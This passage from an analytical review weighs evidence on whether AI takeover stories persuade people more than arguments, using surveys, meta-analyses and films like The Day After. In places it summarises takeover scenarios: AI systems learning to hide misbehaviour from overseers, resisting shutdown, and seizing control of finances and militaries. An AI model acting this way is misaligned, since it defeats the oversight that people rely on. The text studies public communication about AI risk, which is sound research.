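| Humans gradually lose control (story) | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The second text is an abstract argument. It compares AI to a genie that grants wishes too literally, and explains that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

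The story describes in some detail how an AI takeover happens. Companies train out whatever misbehaviour they catch, so their AI systems learn not to get caught. Two unnamed people argue over whether to release a powerful new product, and fear of competitors settles the argument in favour of release. AI systems come to manage company finances and military strategy, and eventually humans can't turn them off. The story explains why nobody stops the takeover, which many short warnings leave out, but it gives no dates and includes no deaths.

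Wilson offered five answers, scored from −1 to 3: less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Someone clicking at random would therefore score 1.0 on average and have a 60% chance of counting as more concerned. In fact, 79% of respondents said they were more concerned. The texts probably had some effect, but Wilson's conclusion that opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable" relies on a scale with three options for more concern and only one for less. When AI Impacts asked people for a probability before and after an argument, only 20% raised their estimate.

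The lopsided scale doesn't explain why the story did best, because all four groups used it. In the answers Wilson reports, the story beat the abstract argument on concern by about 0.58 SD. That gap is just significant at the usual 5% level when tested alone (*p* ≈ 0.047), but it is the largest of the six possible gaps between the four texts. Wilson's test, which compares all four texts at once, gives *p* = 0.18, so differences at least this large would turn up about 18% of the time if every text worked equally well. For regulation, *p* was 0.40. An advantage of 0.58 SD would also be surprisingly large for one short text over another, and small studies often exaggerate the differences they find.

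The two texts also differed in more than format. The story was longer, and one of its characters says "Let's regulate all AI companies", which may help explain why 24 of its 25 readers became more supportive of regulation. The abstract argument starts with definitions and a thermostat example. Its readers reported a smaller rise in concern than people who spent half as long reading a list of worried experts, so a livelier argument might have closed the gap with the story. Both texts also mention real incidents, such as a Microsoft chatbot threatening a philosophy professor, and real incidents can persuade people without any scenario. In the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a real incident made catastrophe seem plausible when warnings from AI executives had not.

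Wilson calls the assignment random but doesn't explain how participants were assigned to the texts, each of which had its own survey. If the surveys opened at different times, they may have attracted different people. Still, this is the only study here that compares a takeover story with an argument, and its result is a decent reason to run a larger study.

### A crisis without a takeover

Another small experiment randomly assigned people to consider a story about AI, but that story stops before any takeover. The 42 participants came from a Telegram channel linked to an online forum where people discuss AI risk. About half first imagined being president of the United States. In the story, the president's advisers report that a Chinese AI system is rapidly improving itself and that China will soon give the system control of its military. The advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike,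 and 38% of these participants authorised one.

Everyone estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China within the next hundred years. People who had considered the crisis gave higher estimates for all four:

| Form of cooperation | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
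| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

A combined test gave *p* = 0.04. But the four answers came from the same people, and someone who is hopeful about inspections is probably hopeful about a pause too. Four differences in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each came from a different group of people.

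A story about the brink of war made people expect more cooperation, which is mildly surprising. Perhaps deciding whether to start a war made the alternatives look better. But we can learn almost nothing about takeover scenarios from this experiment. It had no question about how likely or worrying an AI takeover is, and the story didn't explain how an AI could defeat humanity, since the danger in it was a rival country with a better AI.

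### An hour with Nate Soares

The Harvard book talk may not be a better test, because the audience may not have heard the takeover scenario in the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took audience questions for 13 minutes.

*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says that Soares compared AI to highly intelligent crabs bred by mad scientists. He used birth control as an analogy to show how a creature can satisfy a drive while defeating its purpose. He also argued that an AI on the internet could improve itself repeatedly, much as humans went from the savannah to nuclear weapons.

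The closest thing to a scenario in that account is an AI that has to keep a social network's users happy. It makes fake users, who are easier to please, and then decides to "eat the Sun" for the energy to make more. The example includes a motive and an outcome, but not the steps between them. The survey therefore seems mostly to have measured the effect of a good speaker presenting an abstract argument with examples.

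Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89 of about 180 attendees. These attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developing it proceed "largely unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 5,000 tries.

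The paper's abstract gives a much larger change, from a median of 50% to one of 70%, mostly because of the answer format. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which counts as 20 points even if the underlying estimate only rose from 59% to 61%, while someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, an increase of about seven people.

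People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row reflects only two people changing their minds. The pattern in the other rows is plausible, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the talk eye-opening might decide in hindsight that they had known only "a little", which would produce some of the same pattern. Asking beforehand would have avoided this.

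The audience was also unusual. Harvard (2026) advertised the talk with the claim that the scramble to create superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction", so the people who chose to spend an evening there were not typical newcomers. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement had little room to rise and reached 96%, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise falls from 6.4 points to about 4.4.

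The survey also had no control group. Attendees had just heard the speaker argue for a high number, and anonymous polling can't entirely remove the pressure to agree with him. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine belief change. But listening to a fluent speaker for an hour could temporarily make people both more worried and more confident, and there was no later survey to check whether the changes lasted.

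The event had an advantage over most message tests because the audience heard both objections and replies. Kestin asked, for example, whether AI systems trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values. Estimates rose at Harvard, where Soares could respond, whereas people who saw unanswered objections in the first AI Impacts poll mostly lowered theirs. The two audiences had little in common, so this comparison is only weak evidence, but people who present a takeover scenario to doubters should probably take questions afterward.

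### News items from 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory tested a wider range of material, when AI risk was much less familiar. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, it showed ten articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch participants, 50 for each item. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

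Participants also listed three events that might cause human extinction. Depending on what they had read or watched, between 26% and 64% of them ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. This is close to a memory test, because the material was about AI causing extinction. The score also couldn't show backlash, because the Observatory counted a fall in AI's ranking as no effect.

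In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, again with 50 people for each. It added a question about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the approximate average changes:

| Item | Chance of extinction (points) | Concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | +11 | +1.3 |
| CNN, video with Stuart Russell | +9 | +1.5 |
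| CNBC, video with Gary Marcus | +9 | +1.3 |
| *The Economist*, "How to stop AI going rogue" | +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | +8 | +0.7 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI pioneer's warning | +4 | +0.9 |

The Observatory did not sort its items by how much mechanism they described. Yudkowsky's *Time* article, which raised estimates most, spends only a few lines on a mechanism. An AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build artificial life. The article mostly argues for shutting down AI development. The other *Time* article raised estimates by 4 points, so the magazine's reputation can't explain the gap between them. In the earlier round, however, a *Washington Post* article headlined "What is the worst-case AI scenario? Human extinction" led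 fewer people to list AI than a *Salon* article of about the same length.

Luck could produce most of the spread in the table. If each person's estimate changes by a random amount with an SD of 15 points, the average change for 50 people has a standard error of about 2 points. Among seven equally persuasive items, the best would then typically beat the worst by nearly 6 points, compared with the observed gap of 7.

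The items also differed in length, speaker and how much people trusted the outlet. More than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *The Economist* and *Time*, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. In the first round, videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. Even the effect of a single item is hard to explain. A CNN clip titled "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race" did especially well in that round, and one commenter on Otto's post credited Stephen Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that most of the clip is an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, who speaks very smoothly.

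Support for a pause rose too. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share who said labs should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the US government to impose a pause if the labs did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Support for both measures was highest among viewers of the CNN and CNBC clips, but the titles of those clips call for such a pause, so these viewers may have been responding to the proposal more than to the danger.

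The average rise in 2022 was 6.8 points, and the Harvard audience's was 6.4. A few minutes with a news item produced nearly the same change as an hour with Soares, although the Harvard audience started from a much higher estimate. The content of a warning may matter less than its authors hope, or most before-and-after studies of warnings may find a rise of about this size. The similarity could also be a coincidence.

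### Who has *AI 2027* persuaded?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether *AI 2027*, its video versions, or the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book changes people's minds, even though *AI 2027* is the most watched and debated scenario.

The available evidence is audience data. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made a video of *AI 2027* that had 8.9 million views by December 2025. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Chana Messinger (2025) thinks it helped that the video tells a story, which people can sit back and follow. The topic also seems to attract viewers, since a BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well.

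However, the average viewing covered only 29% of the video, or nearly ten minutes, so at most 29% of viewings can have reached the end, and fewer than half can have got past the 60% mark. The takeover comes late in *AI 2027*, so millions of those views probably ended before it, while the AI systems were still working for the company.

The reactions don't measure persuasion either. About 97% of the votes on the video were likes, but people who click "like" may have agreed already or just enjoyed the production. One viewer praised the lighting. Others complained that the video was too speculative, fear-mongering, or too credulous about AI reaching superintelligence. Messinger also links to a critique by Matt Reardon, who mostly objected that the video does not make an argument. Comments like these help identify what puts people off, but they don't show how many silent viewers became more worried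 and how many were unmoved.

Even people who do become more worried may not know which part of the account worried them. In 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), presenter Aric Floyd introduces a video based on the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He writes that the book left him more worried, but Soares's analogy about a plane is what he "can't get out of [his] head".

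Press coverage is even weaker evidence, because a journalist can publicize a scenario while thinking it absurd. Some writers may not even have read the scenario they covered. Several Chinese articles and posts describe *AI 2027* as 76 pages long, although it has 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

Reach matters for changing public opinion, because a story that persuades a small share of its viewers can still change more minds than a strong argument that few people finish. But view counts don't measure how many viewers were persuaded. When a commenter asked what the videos were meant to achieve, Messinger replied that the team had not settled on a final measure, "so we don't know how much impact we're having".

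The missing evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, the 4,710 people needed to detect a difference of 0.1 SD between any two of three groups would cost about $7,400. The *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000, including staff time. Paying people to watch a half-hour video would cost several times more than Wilson's three-minute surveys, but a written scenario could be as short as Wilson's.

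## Do stories persuade better than arguments and statistics?

Until someone runs that test, most of the evidence on stories has to come from other subjects, such as vaccination, prejudice and public spending. People given a story are usually more persuaded than people given nothing. It is much less clear that a story persuades better than an argument or statistics with the same information, and the best estimate of its advantage in changing beliefs is close to zero.

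### Getting lost in a story

The usual explanation for why stories might persuade better is narrative transportation, the experience of being lost in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define it as a melding of attention, imagery and feelings, all focused on the story's events. They suggest several ways it could change beliefs. Events in a story may feel like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers may also grow fond of a character and adopt that character's views.

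The most important suggestion for AI takeover scenarios is that absorbed readers do less counterarguing, meaning they think of fewer objections. Green and Brock build on the idea that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. Someone absorbed in a story temporarily loses touch with the knowledge they would use to check an argument, and doesn't want to stop and check. If this is right, a doubter who would reject the second sentence of an abstract argument might read a whole takeover scenario before objecting to anything.

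Green and Brock measure transportation with 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. The statements include "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "The events in the narrative have changed my life", and four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters. To check whether scores differed between stories, Green and Brock gave each of 38 students one of two versions of a story about a little girl's trip to a shopping mall. In one, a psychiatric patient stabs her to death, and in the other, a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle. The murder version averaged 74 and the clown version 62.

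In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read the murder story. Afterwards, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did. They also leaned further towards restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, although this second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made no difference to how absorbed students were. This is mildly encouraging for people who write invented scenarios, though about a third of the students couldn't say afterwards which version they had read.

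Everyone in that experiment read the same story, so the result shows which readers the story moved more, but not whether an essay on violent crime would have moved them as much.

The evidence on counterarguing has a similar weakness. Green and Brock first tried the standard method of asking people to list their thoughts and then counting the objections. Readers wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against any claim about psychiatric patients. In a second experiment, with 69 students, they asked readers to go back through the story and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 on average and the less absorbed half about 11. Causation could run either way, because a reader who keeps noticing false notes will have trouble getting absorbed. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004)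 found that absorbed readers also thought a story more realistic, which fits both directions equally well.

In the second experiment, Green and Brock used random assignment to try to separate the two. They told some students to imagine themselves as the dead girl's sister and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. The students looking for hard words scored 65 for absorption and the others 74, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several of those looking for hard words admitted that they had got caught up in the story and forgotten to look. The instructions had no significant effect on beliefs. Green and Brock's best evidence that absorption causes persuasion comes from a later experiment with 258 students and a less gripping story, in which instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with what the story implied.

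Later researchers made the theory stronger but harder to test. *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) summarises the communication researchers Slater and Rouner as arguing that transportation and counterarguing are mutually exclusive. On this view, a reader who can still argue back wasn't absorbed enough, so a sceptic who objects to every line of a takeover scenario is not evidence against the theory. But the theory also doesn't predict whether sceptics will become absorbed, which the scenario's writer needs to know. Green and Appel (2024) explain that this depends on the person, the text and the situation. For example, a sceptic who reads a scenario because a worried friend insisted on it may be less likely to become absorbed.

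*Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* tested the scale by giving 125 people the same story as text or as video. The scale turned out to measure more than one thing, and its parts were related to each other differently in the two formats. So it would be risky to use its scores to decide whether *AI 2027* is more absorbing to read or to watch.

### Stories against nothing, and against arguments

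The meta-analysis *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 randomised comparisons, with 24,380 participants in total, that tested films, television series, radio dramas and other recorded stories. In 63 of the comparisons, the control group got no message or an unrelated one. In the other 14, it got equivalent information without a story, which is much closer to testing a scenario against an argument.

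These are the average effects in SDs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far off each estimate could be through chance.

| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one | Story against a non-narrative message |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
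| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| All outcomes | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

The first column of results is good evidence that stories persuade people. The second column, which compares stories with non-narrative messages, has almost the same overall average, but its interval runs from a small disadvantage for stories to a very large advantage. Taken literally, the two averages would mean that stories beat non-narrative messages by about as much as they beat no message at all, so non-narrative messages would persuade hardly anybody, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two sets of studies differ in other ways, or the second column's average of 0.23 is too high. The large but very uncertain figure for attitudes probably raises it.

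Of the outcomes in the table, beliefs are the closest to perceived likelihood. Stories changed them by 0.32 SD compared with nothing and by 0.01 SD compared with the same information in another form. This is the pattern we would expect if the information persuaded people and the story added nothing. The interval is too wide to be sure, but these studies give little support to the idea that a takeover scenario raises people's estimates of the danger more than an argument does.

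Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, also pooled 14 studies, but their results were more favourable to stories. They found that a single story had a stronger effect than a non-narrative message on attitudes and intentions immediately, and on attitudes, intentions and behaviour later. Beliefs are not among the outcomes listed as showing a stronger effect at either time. The two analyses may not cover the same studies, because Rahmani and colleagues left out written stories.

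That omission matters because most takeover scenarios are written. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 SD). Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Perhaps the print studies just covered harder topics, such as giving up smoking. But if the difference is real, someone who can afford only one version of a scenario should make a video.

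The evidence on whether stories persuade better than statistics is mixed. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) reports that stories about the environment raise people's perception of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depends more on circumstances. Environmental damage is a better comparison for AI risk than cancer screening is, because the worst of it also lies in the future. But across 50 studies of health and other subjects, with 13,113 participants, the advantage of stories over statistics was a correlation of 0.016, or about 0.03 SD. The interval includes zero and reaches no higher than 0.09 SD. An experiment would need more than 15,000 people per group to detect a difference of about 0.03 SD. There are no statistics on past AI takeovers, though, so people who write about takeovers seldom have to choose between stories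 and statistics.

Stories can have lasting effects. When stories were compared with no message or an unrelated one, Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 SD immediately after exposure and 0.20 SD between a week and two years later. The difference could be due to chance, but the figures come from different studies, and online experiments hardly ever include a follow-up. When researchers questioned the same people more than once, the effect nearly always shrank, although in some cases part of it lasted more than a year. The effects of arguments can also last. In Scott Alexander's experiment, people who read the AI essays still had about two thirds of their added concern a month later.

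How people come across a story matters at least as much as when researchers question them. The average effect was 0.32 SD in laboratory experiments and 0.11 SD in field experiments, though the true field effect could be zero. People in a laboratory finish the story because researchers ask them to, while people at home can stop partway, as most viewers of the *AI 2027* video did.

But people at home also choose what to start watching, and Rahmani and colleagues think the main advantage of stories may be their ability to draw large and varied audiences. In several of the studies, participants enjoyed the story more than an informational version of the same content. The studies don't show whether participants would also have been more likely to choose the story, because none of those that compared a story with a non-narrative message let people choose whether to watch.

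### One victim or thousands

Ward and Noetel tested a narrower idea, the identifiable victim effect, on AI harms. People tend to feel more for one person they can picture than for thousands in a statistic, and to offer more help. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, concern was 0.06 higher on the concern scale after a text about a single victim than after one with statistics (*p* = 0.016).

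That difference is probably real but certainly small. Even on a five-point scale, 0.06 would be only 1.5% of the range. Readers might expect a larger difference from the phrase "make it vivid" in the title.

Ward and Noetel attribute the whole difference to vividness. Participants rated the victim stories as more vivid, and in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06. The remaining 0.02 was not significant, so Ward and Noetel call the effect "fully mediated". However, that 0.02 has a standard error of 0.03, so the true figure could be as high as 0.08, which would mean that most of the effect did not pass through vividness. Ward and Noetel also checked whether a single victim made a risk feel more controllable, and found no sign that this affected concern.

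A figure caption in their post describes the victim stories as *less* vivid than the statistical ones, which is almost certainly a slip. In the analysis, switching from a victim to statistics lowered concern through its effect on vividness. If the statistical texts had been more vivid, vividness must have made people less worried, and the advice to be vivid would be backwards.

The nerve-agent story did best even though it was invented and the others drew on news reports. But a nerve agent is a more frightening subject than biased facial recognition, and the study doesn't show how the same story would have done if it had been true.

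None of the texts was about AI takeover. One reader of the post doubted that the result would apply to takeover stories, suspecting that they backfire when they get too specific. Ward and Noetel acknowledge a different difficulty, that an AI takeover could kill billions of people but hasn't killed anyone yet. They suggest replacing an odd thought experiment, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, with the point that AI systems could earn money and rent enough hardware to run billions of copies of themselves. This is easier to picture, but it has no victim, so their experiment doesn't show that it would persuade better. Another reader pointed out that the strawberry example was only meant to illustrate a technical problem.

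A writer could still give a takeover scenario an identifiable victim. The 91-word scenario in the first section ends with most people dead and doesn't follow any of them. One version could keep the same steps and follow a nurse in a city where food has stopped arriving, and another could instead give the number of cities where this has happened. Testing both versions with Ward and Noetel's method would show whether following the nurse makes a difference.

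### A story about the reader's own life

The As-If Machine, the writing tool that Ashkinaze and colleagues built, goes further by making the reader the main character. It asks people about their circumstances, writes an opening for their story, forecasts how events would affect them and suggests ways to continue whenever they pause. Participants wrote for about six or seven minutes and accepted roughly one in six of its suggestions. The tool mostly added concrete details, leaving participants to supply the feelings.

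The two experiments, one on science funding (1,007 people) and one on satellites (894 people), compared co-writing against both an expert's story and unrelated writing. The last row of this table shows the estimated effect of the expert's story on its own, calculated by subtracting one comparison from the other. Closeness means how close a risk feels to one's own life. All figures are in standard deviations (SDs).

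| Comparison | Closeness, science | Policy, science | Closeness, satellites | Policy, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-written story against expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Co-written story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert's story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The last row is the most relevant to a published takeover scenario, because all its readers see the same text. The experts' stories made both risks feel much closer but hardly changed people's policy views. With around 300 people per group, a difference smaller than about 0.16 SD could easily be due to chance, so neither policy figure is distinguishable from zero.

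The science story is a poor stand-in for a warning, since it is about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The satellite story, from a NATO workshop, is a better one because it describes how an attack on satellites would disrupt everyday life.

Some of the gain in closeness follows almost by definition, because one question asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining it. Answers to the policy questions are harder to shift this way, which makes the 0.54 for satellites impressive.

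Ashkinaze and colleagues think policy attitudes moved more on satellites than on science funding because fewer people had settled opinions about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding among people who hadn't used the tool on that topic, compared with 0.7% for satellites. The researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so another difference between the two experiments could explain the result. If they are right, AI risk was probably more like satellites a few years ago and is becoming more like science funding, now that people hear about it often and liberals and conservatives have begun to differ on it.

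The satellite stories may also have taught people more. Many co-writers said they had discovered how much of their day relied on satellites, and card payments came up especially often. An ordinary explanation could also have provided this information about how one event leads to another. About one in six complaints about the satellite stories was that they described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security could prevent it.

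Familiarity with a topic seems to make people more absorbed in a story about it but less persuaded by it. *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion*, which reviews a decade of research, lists familiarity among the strongest influences on narrative transportation, and Green found that readers with relevant experience became more absorbed. But the As-If Machine generally had larger effects on people who knew little about the topic. Perhaps people who know a subject have already made up their minds about it.

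### Was it closeness or absorption?

The co-written stories apparently didn't persuade people by absorbing them, even though transportation, or absorption in a story, is the leading theory of why stories persuade. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined both experiments and compared the co-writers with the readers of the experts' stories, 1,265 people in all. Co-writing raised closeness by 0.37 SD, and each additional SD of closeness went with 0.42 SD more policy support. Co-writing therefore seems to have raised support by about 0.15 SD through closeness alone (0.37 × 0.42). Another 0.05 SD passed from closeness through absorption to support, while the effect through absorption alone was zero.

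The comparison suggests that making a story personal makes it feel closer but not more absorbing. Both groups had a story, however, so the comparison can't show whether being absorbing makes a story more persuasive than a dry argument. Testing that would require a group that read the argument.

The calculation also can't prove that closeness changed anyone's mind about policy. People were randomly assigned to co-write a story, so the 0.37 is a causal effect. The 0.42 is only a correlation between answers that the same people gave in one sitting, because how close they felt to satellites wasn't randomly assigned. Someone who worries about infrastructure in general would probably say both that satellites matter to their life and that the government should protect them. Multiplying the two numbers would then count support that came from the worry as an effect of closeness.

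Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the result. It would need to produce a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.40 for science funding and at least 0.56 for satellites. Those are fairly strong correlations, though 0.40 is not implausible when the same person answers two sets of questions about the same subject.

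The science-funding figures give a more specific reason to doubt the estimated effect of closeness. Compared with unrelated writing, the exercise had an estimated effect through closeness of 0.33 SD, but its total effect on attitudes was only 0.10 SD and was not significant. If closeness added 0.33 SD, something else about the exercise must have reduced the effect by 0.23 SD. That is possible, since about 13% of complaints about the science stories came from people who had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy issue. The simpler explanation is that the correlation overstates the effect of closeness.

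To test whether making a danger feel closer changes which policies people support, a researcher would have to assign closeness at random. One group could read a takeover scenario set in their own town while another reads the same scenario set on the other side of the world. If the first group finds the danger closer but supports the same policies, aiming for closeness wouldn't help writers win support for them.

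### Stories in real arguments

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the message. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) instead studied arguments that people had of their own accord on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Seven students labelled 620 posts and comments as stories or not, and rated features such as suspense. Nabhani and colleagues trained language models on those labels, then applied the models to 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015.

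Comments that were one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after controlling for their length and for differences between the people involved. Deltas are rare, so this would raise a typical comment's chance from roughly 1.1% to 1.8%.

This doesn't show that adding a story to a comment would raise its chances of persuading someone. People presumably tell a story when they have a good one, and some topics suit stories better than others. A story can also be evidence. In an example from Nabhani and colleagues, a commenter defends the advice to "be yourself" by describing how it eventually improved their dates. This is first-hand evidence that the advice worked for somebody, which nobody can give about a future AI takeover.

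Two earlier analyses of the same forum, one of them by Nabhani, found little connection between stories and persuasion. Nabhani and colleagues emphasise that their new study measured how story-like each comment was, instead of sorting comments into stories and non-stories. But they also found a strong link when they used simple sorting, so the finer scale can't be the main reason their result differs from the earlier ones. The new models probably identify different comments as stories than the old models did. If so, the result depends on which software identifies the stories, and it needs checking on another forum.

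Among the individual story features, a clear sequence of events, which is the main thing a takeover scenario offers, went with only 6% higher odds of a delta per SD. The increase was 3% for well-defined characters who drive the action, 16% for suspense, and 82% for curiosity about missing details. Surprise went with 11% lower odds, but with higher odds when Nabhani and colleagues recorded only whether it was present, so that result is weak evidence. A scenario that sets out every step in order gives doubters the explanation they asked for but leaves them with fewer missing details to be curious about. That might make it less persuasive on ChangeMyView, though people who post there have volunteered to have their minds changed, so the same may not be true of other readers.

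## How did films about nuclear war, climate disaster and killer robots affect viewers?

Two films that tell detailed stories about a catastrophe each reached tens of millions of people. *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast in November 1983, depicts a nuclear attack on American civilians and the misery that follows. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood film, climate change abruptly brings on a new ice age. Both films seem to have made people more worried for a while, but the evidence that either one made people expect the catastrophe it depicts is much weaker.

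In the main studies of both films, people chose whether to watch, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers before the film started.

### Nuclear war on television

For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

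Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the controversy around it contributed to this, which is plausible, since the film generated weeks of media coverage (Overpeck, 2012). Someone who missed it could still have read about it or argued about it at work. Non-viewers were therefore a poor control group, and we can't separate the effect of the film from that of the controversy. Everyone had also answered questions about nuclear war two weeks earlier, which may have prompted some of them to think about it.

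Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of other studies of *The Day After* in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and concluded that the film mainly made people think about nuclear war, an effect that faded after several weeks. People also became more pessimistic about what the film depicted, such as food supplies, medical care and social order after an attack. But Fiske cites 14 papers that found no effect on people's views about nuclear policy. Some used national samples and others a single classroom, and they questioned people from minutes to months after the broadcast. The lack of effect may be partly because 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, so support had little room to grow.

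Schofield and Pavelchak report that the film changed people's estimates of the probability of nuclear war, while Fiske reports that it left them essentially unchanged. They also disagree about whether the film made people feel less able to influence events. Fiske wrote three years earlier and relied on Schofield and Pavelchak's first reports, so their later paper may include results that Fiske didn't have. Either way, studies of the film are weak evidence that vividly depicting a catastrophe makes people think it more likely.

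*The Day After* mostly shows what a nuclear war would do to people, and learning that food would run out after such a war is no strong reason to think one is coming. The film is therefore a reasonable test of the end of a takeover scenario, where food stops reaching the cities, but a poor test of the earlier steps, which are meant to convince a doubter that this ending is possible.

The film's effect on mood was large but brief. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) tested 37 people immediately before and after they watched the film, most of them at a Unitarian church or a medical school. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80. Three days later, it was back to its starting level among the 19 people who returned the final questionnaire. The study had no control group, and about a third of the participants had been active in groups that raised awareness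 of nuclear war, so they were not a typical audience.

Daniel and colleagues compared this rise with the results of an older study, in which students watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. Men's anxiety rose by 14 points after the woodworking film and by 11 points after *The Day After*. (The paper gives two different figures for women's anxiety after *The Day After*, so the comparison for women is unreliable.) The 11-point figure comes from only 13 men, but it suggests that a film about the destruction of civilisation isn't necessarily more frightening than one about workshop accidents. Daniel and colleagues suggest that the accidents may have seemed closer to everyday life.

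### A new ice age in two countries

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans a week before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* and again four weeks later. Both surveys were nationally representative, and the second included extra viewers to compare with people who hadn't seen the film. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports that the film considerably affected how viewers perceived the risk of global warming.

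In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later essay about the study, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age, as it does in the film. These differences remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors. But people who already worried about the climate may have been keener to see the film, and controlling for age or party doesn't fully remove that difference.

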